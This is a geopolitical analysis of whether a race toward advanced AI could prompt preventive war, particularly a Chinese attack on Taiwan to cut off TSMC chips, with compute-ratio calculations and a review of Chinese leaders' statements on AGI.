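In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research organization, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) explains the four variables in their framework: the power shift that leaders expect, how well different ways of preventing it would work, what the state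 would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

They think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Clark infers from their work that if AI spreads fairly slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. Powell made the same point about speed. Fearon, whose argument about countermeasures appears in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that the shift in power would be large enough to prompt an attack.

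According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about the shift could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

The decision to attack also depends on whether an attack would work. Burdette and Demelash recommend making AI development harder to stop by dispersing and hardening data centers and building spare ones. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, replies that compute is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage, and that defending it would take the United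 States a lot of time and money. Both mainly discuss attacks on data centers, whereas a war over Taiwan would cut off future chips but leave the chips already in America running.

Burdette and Demelash describe leaders who might gamble on war because they hold four beliefs at once: that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that this shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, that force can prevent it, and that the fighting will not become a general war with the same result. The need for all four helps explain why an attack looks unlikely. If leaders had an even chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, they would hold all four only about one time in 16. In practice the beliefs probably go together, which would raise that chance, since a leader who is terrified of AGI is also more likely to persuade himself that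 a strike would work.

The last variable, whether conflict seems inevitable, covers both war and the fear that a stronger rival will make intolerable demands. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. In the paper's model, the rival attacks if the chance that the United States would exploit its advantage exceeds the harm from war divided by the harm from being exploited. Suppose Chinese leaders gave each of the three an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true. They would see a one-in-eight chance that all three were true, and war would make sense only if being exploited were more than eight times as bad as the war. If the war removed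 only half the danger, being exploited would have to be more than 16 times as bad.

American intentions could also change. Patell and Guest point out that a government can make a promise sincerely and still break it, because new leaders arrive or the same leaders change their minds once they have overwhelming power. The commitment problem can therefore arise even if nobody is lying. Beijing would have to judge the intentions of whoever is president when the advantage arrives, and elections make it hard to predict who that will be.

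Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows it works and may have better weapons because of it. Their finding implies that, if the United States led, a Chinese attack to stop it from getting AGI would be less likely than an American attack to stop China from catching up. The American attack would target Chinese data centers and would not require a war over Taiwan.

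### The argument that a race invites war

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence would be far more dangerous. They start from two assumptions that some Americans use to argue for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and could rationally attack to stop it. Nuclear retaliation would be just as great a threat, but Chinese leaders might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, though it would be preventive.

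They see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war: China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, the United States might hide how close it was, or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. They consider secrecy unlikely to work because a project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff. The third requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because China could erase the American lead by stealing research and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

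They dismiss the possibility that China does not understand the importance of superintelligence because, they argue, the United States would then have no reason to race. But American companies compete with one another for customers, and would continue to do so even if China had no interest in superintelligence. Beijing could therefore see rapid American progress and not take it seriously, which would make that progress less likely to cause a war.

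As evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak support because the players were not risking their own cities, but it does show that people who accept the premises of such a game find an attack a natural move.

Much of the disagreement with Burdette and Demelash is about which conditions will hold. Katzke and Futerman assume without argument that AI will bring a rapid, decisive advantage and that both governments understand this, because they aim to show that the case for racing defeats itself. Burdette and Demelash also think an attack is most likely under conditions close to these. Their overall estimate is low because they doubt leaders will ever believe both that AI will bring such an advantage and that force would work.

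Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so they do not think a race is inevitable. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But this threshold depends on the low reward for racing alone. If that reward were 9, the state would need to think the chance was more than 50%, and a government that expected superintelligence to give it command of the world might well put the reward that high. The game also does not include attacking as a separate option. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that adding shared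 dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create the conditions for cooperation.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and a 60% chance that, if so, China would act to delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the two gives a 42% chance of such action. This is compatible with a low probability of war, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, and thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the methods become more violent. A state has less reason to start a war if it can hire criminals to cut cables instead.

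Delaney's list of methods does not include an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. Taiwan comes up instead as a place where fighting might already have broken out, which would make attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States seem less outlandish. A war over Taiwan could therefore lead to an attack on American AI even if fear of AI had not caused the war.

### Would fear of AI be enough? The Cuban comparison

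Rendall and colleagues accept that fear of a decisive shift in power has led to preventive wars in the past, but give several reasons to doubt it would here. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI program might not be possible. Both China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

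The doubt that advanced AI is more than science fiction is the one most likely to weaken as AI improves. The same paper quotes a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American officials no longer regard advanced AI as a fantasy. But Trump's claim does not mean that he expects AI to disarm a nuclear power, and a Chinese attack would depend more on Beijing's view of AI than on Washington's.

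It is harder to tell whether a rival's activity is harmless. Training a more capable model looks much the same from outside whether its owner wants a better coding assistant or a better weapon. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for an attack and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. Delaney agrees that there is no clear line but thinks the ambiguity can also deter the leading state, because it does not know how far it can go before a rival attacks.

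Rendall and colleagues also think that leaders might risk nuclear war anyway, especially if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States took that risk. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy considered air strikes and an invasion, but chose a naval quarantine to stop more weapons from arriving. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would be removed from Turkey.

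In one respect, the Cuban missile crisis supports their worry even more strongly than they suggest. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and the missiles in Cuba would have narrowed its lead but come nowhere near giving Moscow a decisive strategic advantage. Kennedy was willing to risk nuclear war over a much smaller shift in power than the one writers on superintelligence have in mind.

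But Kennedy also had advantages that a leader worried about AI would lack. He had photographs of the missiles and knew roughly when they would be ready to fire, whereas Xi could not tell from photographs how capable an American model was. Kennedy's quarantine acted directly on the weapons shipments he wanted to stop, but a quarantine of Taiwan would affect American AI only through its future supply of chips. The settlement also did not depend much on trust, because American planes and ships could watch the missiles leave. The Soviet Union eased the commitment problem by giving up the weapons. The United States could not remove its AI knowledge in the same way, and it is much less clear what it could visibly give up.

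The crisis also nearly went wrong in ways nobody had planned, and Rendall and colleagues worry about a similar danger over Taiwan. They argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the strait more likely to turn into a war. If either side feared that AI could find its submarines or missile launchers, it might be quicker to shoot in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken.

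In Fearon's analysis of pre-emptive war, two states can keep a bargain only if neither would do better by attacking first. Suppose China's chance of winning would be 0.6 if it struck first and 0.4 if it struck second. If the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stake, are less than the difference of 0.2, any division of the stake would leave at least one side better off attacking first. AI could widen that difference by making surprise cyberattacks more effective, or leaders might believe it had even if it hadn't. In a crisis over a Taiwanese election, with both fleets already at sea, that belief could tempt either government to strike first, even if neither had planned a war over AI.

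## Would cutting off Taiwan's chips erase an American AI lead?

AI would give China a reason to attack Taiwan only if the attack would hold back American AI. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explained how it might, starting with the silicon shield, the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island. A war would have cut China off from those chips too, which gave Beijing a reason to leave the factories alone. Since 2022, however, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the fewer of them China gets, the less it would lose if the factories stopped.

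American companies' narrow lead over Chinese developers still depends largely on Taiwan's chips. For Chinese leaders who feared a permanent American lead, an attack could therefore both take Taiwan and deprive the United States of its advantage. But TSMC is building factories in Arizona, and once those can supply American companies without help from Taiwan, cutting off the island will achieve much less. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the factories were unlikely to reach that point before 2030, so on their account the incentive to attack is greatest before then.

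Congress heard a similar worry a month later, in a House Oversight Committee hearing published as *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, testified that America's AI lead came from its advantage in chips and data centers. He said that without export controls, China would overtake the United States within years because it was adding so much more electricity. Asked about Taiwan, he said that over 90% of the most advanced AI processors came from there and that losing the supply would cause a global depression.

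Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* went further than Hammond, inferring that a takeover might give China's leaders "an enduring advantage" in AI and that they might accept a depression to get it. It cited Hammond's worry that America could build AGI only for China to put it into factories and get the growth. But Hammond was answering a question about what would happen if the United States fell behind in AI, not one about Taiwan. He said that in an invasion or blockade TSMC "would not be long for the world", which the article left out. If he is right, China could deny America access to TSMC's factories but could not use them itself.

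### How far has production moved to Arizona?

Making an AI chip takes two main stages, and Taiwan dominates both. A factory, or fab, first prints processors onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of fast memory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American AI data centers. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

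TSMC has made progress in Arizona since Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote. By July 2026 its first fab there was increasing its output of 4-nanometer chips and contributing to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC planned to move equipment into a second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into a third in September 2027. On December 4 it broke ground on a fifth phase. The target for producing 3-nanometer chips, a newer generation, is the third quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

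Packaging is further behind. In 2025, even processors made in Arizona had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, signed a 10-year agreement in June 2026 to expand advanced packaging in Arizona. TSMC also plans to build its own packaging plants there. Until enough of this capacity opens, a war that closed Taiwan's packaging plants could leave Arizona making processors that few companies elsewhere could package.

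The Arizona fabs also supply other customers, including Apple, which gets 100 million chips a year from them, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Washington could order TSMC to make AI processors there instead, but switching a production line takes time and would not solve the packaging problem.

So 2030 is still a reasonable guess for when the United States could manage without Taiwan's chips. A Chinese leader who wanted to exploit American dependence could therefore wait until around the end of the decade instead of acting in 2027, and the PLA would probably be better prepared by then.

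### What would China lose?

The claim that China has little left to lose is weaker. It depends on how many Taiwanese chips China still gets, which changed several times in 2026.

In January the United States eased its policy on the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and began to consider export applications individually. Officials approved licenses to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the records listed them as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed processors to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. It then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*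 (2026).

Beijing was itself limiting chip imports to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected American export controls to weaken the silicon shield, but Beijing's own import limits have also been weakening it.

A government that planned to cut off the world's supply of AI chips soon would have reason to let those 600,000 chips in first. Beijing could still admit them at short notice, and greater self-sufficiency would make a later war less damaging to China. But turning away chips that Chinese companies want looks more like a long industrial campaign than preparation for a war in 2027.

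Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centers abroad. In November, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule to restrict this (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Smuggling is another source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research comparing countries, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Epoch AI notes that these figures cover only hardware that physically entered China, so rented compute would be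 additional. Since Nvidia's advanced chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, a war would stop most of the smuggled supply as well as the licensed supply.

Chinese factories could replace only part of the loss. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* says SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, has been stuck at 7 nanometers for years because the United States blocked it from getting extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output could be about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. South Korean and American companies are the main makers of that memory, and a war might well cut China off from them.

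The controls also do not restrict most of China's chip imports, since they target advanced processors, not the ordinary chips used in cars, appliances and factory equipment. Epoch AI traced chips through both countries' economies, modeled the effects of a Taiwan shock, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. The silicon shield has weakened for AI but is still substantial for the Chinese economy as a whole.

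### Who has the compute now?

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in AI model quality. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to 何. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

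Other estimates give different shares because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. An Epoch AI count from May 2025, based on where large clusters of AI chips were located, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reported that the Chinese academician Wu Hequan put the American share at 46% and the Chinese share at 21%, but his figures were for computing capacity in general.

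The gap also appears in individual data centers. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

### How far would the American lead fall?

A simple example shows how much it matters that a war would stop only new chips.

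Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 12, and both stocks would normally grow 2.25-fold a year. After 20 months without a war, each stock would be 3.86 times its current size, so each country's planned additions equal 2.86 times its current stock. Now suppose a war cuts off Taiwan's chips for those 20 months. The United States receives only 10% of its planned additions, from Arizona and other suppliers, while China receives 50%, mostly from its own factories.

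The United States would then have 75 × (1 + 0.1 × 2.86), or 96.5 units of compute. China would have 12 × (1 + 0.5 × 2.86), or 29.2 units. The United States would still have about 3.3 times as much compute as China, down from about 6.3 times, even though China kept a share of its planned additions five times as large.

Those inputs are illustrative. To rerun the example with other figures, let A be the planned additions as a multiple of the existing stock, and let u and c be the shares of those additions that the United States and China still receive. The new ratio is

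old ratio × (1 + uA) / (1 + cA).

Epoch AI's shares since 2022 give a starting ratio of 72 to 10, or 7.2. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's total stock of compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to match it, so 2.5 is the better guide to the near future.

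Without Taiwan's chips, China would probably receive less than half of the AI compute it plans to add. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, makes less than 4% as much as Nvidia, or about 2.5% of the world's supply. China receives about 10% of that supply, so Huawei provides roughly a quarter of what China gets. Smaller Chinese designers would add to this amount, but losing foreign memory would reduce it.

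| Case, over 20 months | US receives | China receives | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example, starting at 6.3 | 10% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Epoch AI's shares, growth of 2.5-fold a year | 10% | 50% | 3.5 |
| The same, growth of 3.3-fold a year | 10% | 50% | 2.8 |
| Growth of 2.5-fold, China relies on Huawei | 10% | 25% | 5.2 |
| The same, but no new chips for the US | 0% | 25% | 3.8 |
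| No new chips for the US, China does well | 0% | 50% | 2.6 |

In every case the United States keeps a lead of more than 2 to 1. If the United States received 10% of its planned additions, the absolute gap would widen unless China received at least 72% of its own. If the United States received nothing and China received half, China would catch up after about two years and ten months.

The result depends on the starting ratio. With the May 2025 cluster shares of 5 to 1, the American lead would fall to 2.4 to 1 if the United States received 10% and China 50%. With Wu's figures, the two countries would end up almost level. But his measure is a poor fit for this calculation because it covers all computing capacity, including machines that have little to do with advanced AI and do not multiply 2.5-fold every year.

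The example also leaves out extra chips that either country could get. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, China would gain 600,000 chips, each with about the same raw processing power as an H100. Together, they would equal roughly 30% of the compute that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies China had at the end of 2025. The United States could buy or requisition chips that would otherwise go to other countries.

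### How quickly would a cut-off work?

A cutoff would set the United States back much more relative to its own plans than relative to China. The next table uses Epoch AI's shares and growth of 2.5-fold a year, and assumes that the United States receives 10% of its planned additions and China receives 50% of its own.

| Months since the cut-off | US compute as a share of what it had planned | US lead over China |
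|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 82% | 6.5 |
| 6 | 67% | 5.9 |
| 12 | 46% | 4.7 |
| 20 | 30% | 3.5 |

After 20 months, American developers would have only as much compute as they had expected to have after four months. That would severely set back plans that assume ever larger data centers. It would also limit how widely companies could use whatever AI they had, since every copy of a model needs chips to run.

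But most of this damage comes late. If a breakthrough were three months away when the war began, American developers would still have more than 80% of the compute they had planned to use. They could also move chips from paying customers to researchers. A Chinese leader who believed the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would have little time left for a cut-off to prevent it. Attacking Taiwan would be more useful against a breakthrough he expected in 2029 or 2030, but he would also have less reason to hurry.

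The effect also depends on how quickly the world is adding chips. If stocks were growing only 1.5-fold a year, the American lead after 20 months would fall from 7.2 to 5.3 instead of to 3.5. So a slowdown in data center construction would make cutting off Taiwan's chips less effective at holding back American AI, even if Arizona produced nothing.

These figures are relevant to the preventive-war example above, in which a state never attacked if war would prevent less than about 39% of the feared shift in power. A smaller compute lead does not translate directly into a smaller military lead, so a Chinese planner would have to be confident about how one affects the other before concluding that the loss of Taiwan's chips would prevent enough of the shift.

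### Could China use the factories itself?

China could overtake the United States much faster if it captured TSMC's fabs in working order. In the example, the United States has 98 units of compute at the end of the 20 months and China has 28. To catch up, China would need the captured fabs to supply about 27% of the chips the United States had expected from all its suppliers.

Factories in a war zone would probably struggle to do that. Fabs need steady electricity, very pure water, chemicals and a constant supply of imported parts, and Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. The fabs' most advanced machines also need service from foreign companies, whose governments would presumably forbid it. Many of the engineers who run the lines might flee or refuse to work. Even undamaged fabs could be idle for most of the 20 months.

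Chinese engineers could still study captured extreme ultraviolet machines, which SMIC has gone years without, even if they could not run them. Captured equipment and documents might help China's own chip industry in the 2030s, but that is very different from taking over the world's AI chip supply in 2027.

A blockade might leave TSMC's factories intact. TSMC could then resume shipping soon after the blockade ended, so the United States would lose months of supply. Beijing could use the threat of another blockade as leverage. But the first blockade would give Washington a strong reason to move production out of Taiwan quickly, and the same threat would be weaker the next time.

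### How long would it take to replace TSMC?

Estimates of how long the United States would need to replace Taiwan's chips range from a few years to decades, partly because people mean different things by it. At the 2025 hearing, Representative Eli Crane said experts often told him it took decades to build the capacity for advanced chips. Hammond replied that it could take that long from scratch, but noted that the Arizona fab was ahead of schedule after only a couple of years. He thought the United States could produce the most advanced chips within a couple of years if it had another round of subsidies like those in the 2022 CHIPS Act. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's date of 2030 is for a "meaningful degree of independence" from Taiwan, a higher standard than making some advanced chips.

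TSMC's record supports a figure between these. It announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began producing 4-nanometer chips there in early 2025. Later fabs should take less time, because the site and some of the workforce already exist. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, the second fab will start producing 3-nanometer chips less than a year after the company began moving equipment in.

TSMC's engineers and research center in Taiwan have helped with all these projects. After an invasion, the company would have to finish its American fabs without much of that help, while competing with other chipmakers for the same machines. TSMC plans a research center in Arizona, which would make it easier to continue without Taiwan. For now, 20 months might be enough to finish a fab already under construction, but not to replace most of Taiwan's output elsewhere.

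### How much of the lead comes from chips?

Compute is only one source of AI progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

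At typical efficiency, about 30,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 100 days. China already has the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s, more than enough for a training run of that size. It may lack the methods to train a model as good as Anthropic's best, and taking chips away from the United States would not give it those methods.

Better algorithms would also keep improving American AI during a cut-off. Suppose they tripled what developers could do with each chip every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After 20 months, American developers could do about six times as much with the chips they had at the start, or about 8.5 times as much counting the few new chips that still arrived. Without a war, they could have done nearly 29 times as much. American AI would therefore become much more capable during the war, though it would end up well behind where it would have been in peacetime.

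Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A year earlier, another Anthropic witness, Chhabra (2025), had told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chips can be the best target for policy even when algorithms account for more of the progress, because governments can block chip shipments much more easily than they can stop good ideas from spreading.

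Chinese developers' experience supports both points. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, matched leading competitors with its R1 model despite using far fewer chips, then had to delay a later model because it did not have enough compute. They put Chinese developers only a few months behind American ones. If China can stay that close with a seventh of the compute, the size of the American chip advantage is a poor measure of the American lead in AI, and a fairly small setback for American developers might be enough for China to catch up.

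### Would Beijing fight over chips?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think political motives matter most, so they treat the chance to hold back American AI as only an extra reason to attack for leaders who already want the island.

The chance to cut off American access to Taiwan's chips gives China some extra reason to take the island. If Xi thought he could take Taiwan and was undecided about when, American dependence on its chips would favor acting before TSMC finished its move to Arizona. But the cutoff is a weak reason on its own, because China would probably suffer more than the United States from the loss of ordinary chips, would risk nuclear war, and would still have less AI compute than the United States at the end.

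Beijing also has less dangerous ways to put pressure on American technology. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which many American manufacturers cannot easily get elsewhere. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warned that this leverage may weaken, which could leave Beijing seeking stronger measures. But export restrictions let Beijing raise the pressure gradually and reverse course if Washington offers a deal, whereas it could not undo an invasion.

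## Do Chinese leaders expect an AI breakthrough?

An attack meant to hold back American AI would make sense to Xi only if he believed that a decisive AI breakthrough was at most a few years away, that American companies would reach it well before Chinese ones, and that China could not catch up afterwards. His public statements and policies suggest that he considers AI extremely important and increasingly risky, but they give little sign that he holds any of those three beliefs.

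All of this evidence is indirect, because Chinese leaders make major decisions in secret. Xi would also have good reasons to hide any expectation of a breakthrough. If he expected the United States to have superintelligence in 2027, saying so would make China look weak and warn Washington that he might act in response. His silence is therefore little evidence of what he believes, and policies that require China to make sacrifices are better evidence than speeches.

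### Xi and the Politburo

In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). He spoke of quantum computing and biotechnology in similar terms. In July he gave a rare speech on AI at a conference in Shanghai, published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?"

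These comparisons could support opposite conclusions about Taiwan. The Party teaches that China fell behind in the industrial age and that foreign powers humiliated it for a century, so a Chinese leader who compares AI to steam power has reason to fear falling behind again. But steam, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, and countries that started late caught up. The closing-window argument holds only if AI could give one country a lasting lead within a few years.

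In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode about the speech, host Jordan Schneider said Beijing seems to see AI as a "normal technology" that should be cheap, widely used and good for exports. His colleague Aqib Zakaria said officials see AI much as they see the internet, as something to spread widely but keep secure. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that Xi also encouraged open-source AI. If a leader expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest, he would have little reason to let Chinese companies give away their best models, though free models also help China win users abroad.

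Xi has become more worried about what AI might do. On July 8 he told scientists that it was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", as Trivium China reported in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his Shanghai speech nine days later contained his first known reference to "loss of control" as a danger specific to AI. She thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a superintelligence might pursue its own goals. An essay published in the Party's top theory journal the day before the speech treated preserving human judgment and power as part of human control.

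Fear of losing control of AI, as distinct from fear of an American lead, gives Xi a reason to talk to Washington, since an accident in either country could harm both. It would give him a reason for war only if he thought that an American company was about to lose control of a very dangerous AI system and that attacking Taiwan would prevent this in time.

The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body after its small Standing Committee, held a study session on AI in April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, translated the official summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). According to the summary, Xi called for better Chinese chips and software and told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, the analyst Paul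 Triolo explains that experts brief the leaders at these sessions and Xi uses them to signal what he wants from an industry. Outsiders see only the summary, so they can tell that the leaders thought AI deserved their time, but not whether anyone asked when AGI might arrive.

### The Five-Year Plan

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 to guide policy through 2030, the Chinese government promises to "explore pathways" toward AGI. The phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. But it was the first mention of AGI in a major national policy document since a brief one at a Politburo session in 2023, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the research group Concordia AI.

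The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence or AI with general uses, and it doesn't always carry the associations that "AGI" has in English. Zilan Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that in 2017 one could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. She thinks that reading is harder to defend now, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately.

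Most analysts see the plan as a program for applying AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasizes the plan's focus on spreading practical uses through the economy. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese companies had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* takes the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing doubts that scaling up current methods is the only route to more general AI. Beijing may also not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept.

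Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that pursuing AGI is a top priority in the Party's technology planning. One of its examples is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with city funding and support from the science ministry. The institute is good evidence that the state supports AGI research, but weaker evidence that the state is in a hurry to build AGI. Its dean, Zhu Song-chun, thinks human intelligence depends on natural abilities such as language and emotion, and the institute works on machines that learn by interacting with people and the physical world.

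The plan is a poor guide to leaders' private fears because it is a public document that many officials negotiate. But slow drafting probably doesn't explain its calm tone. Trivium noted that the plan included AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, even though they had become popular only a few months earlier. The leadership therefore had time to express urgency about AGI in March if it had wanted to. The plan came out eight months before forecasters moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher up to 2027, so it can't show how Beijing views those forecasts.

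Budgets would be better evidence in principle, since an emergency AGI program would be expensive. But Chinese public money for AI passes through ministries, state funds, banks and local governments, and the published defense budget has little detail. Some of the visible spending has gone to robots. Qian describes local governments funding training centers where hundreds of robots practice real-world tasks.

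### What companies and scientists expect

Chinese company leaders are much more willing than officials to talk about AGI, according to High Capacity's newsletter article *Does China care about AGI?* (2026). The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) had earlier called the story of a race "powerful, yet misleading". Some executives also have a commercial reason to talk about AGI. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, described his route to AGI shortly before the company went public.

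Zhang and several prominent scientists have a different route in mind from the one American companies describe. OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to speed up its own development by writing code and doing research. In Qian's reconstruction of the Chinese route, developers first build a model that handles images and sound as well as text. They add a "world model", which predicts the effects of the system's actions. Then they put the system in a robot, let it act, and use the results to improve the model. This loop is slower than a software-only one because robots have to move objects in real time.

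This theory suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. If AGI needs years of robot experience, an American lead in compute is less important, and China has time to improve its own chips. Qian suspects that the shortage of compute encouraged the theory, though she thinks many of its supporters sincerely believe it. Whatever their motives, the theory would have the same effect on the timing of a war. A Politburo that accepted it would have little reason to fear an American software breakthrough in 2027, and might even think waiting would benefit China.

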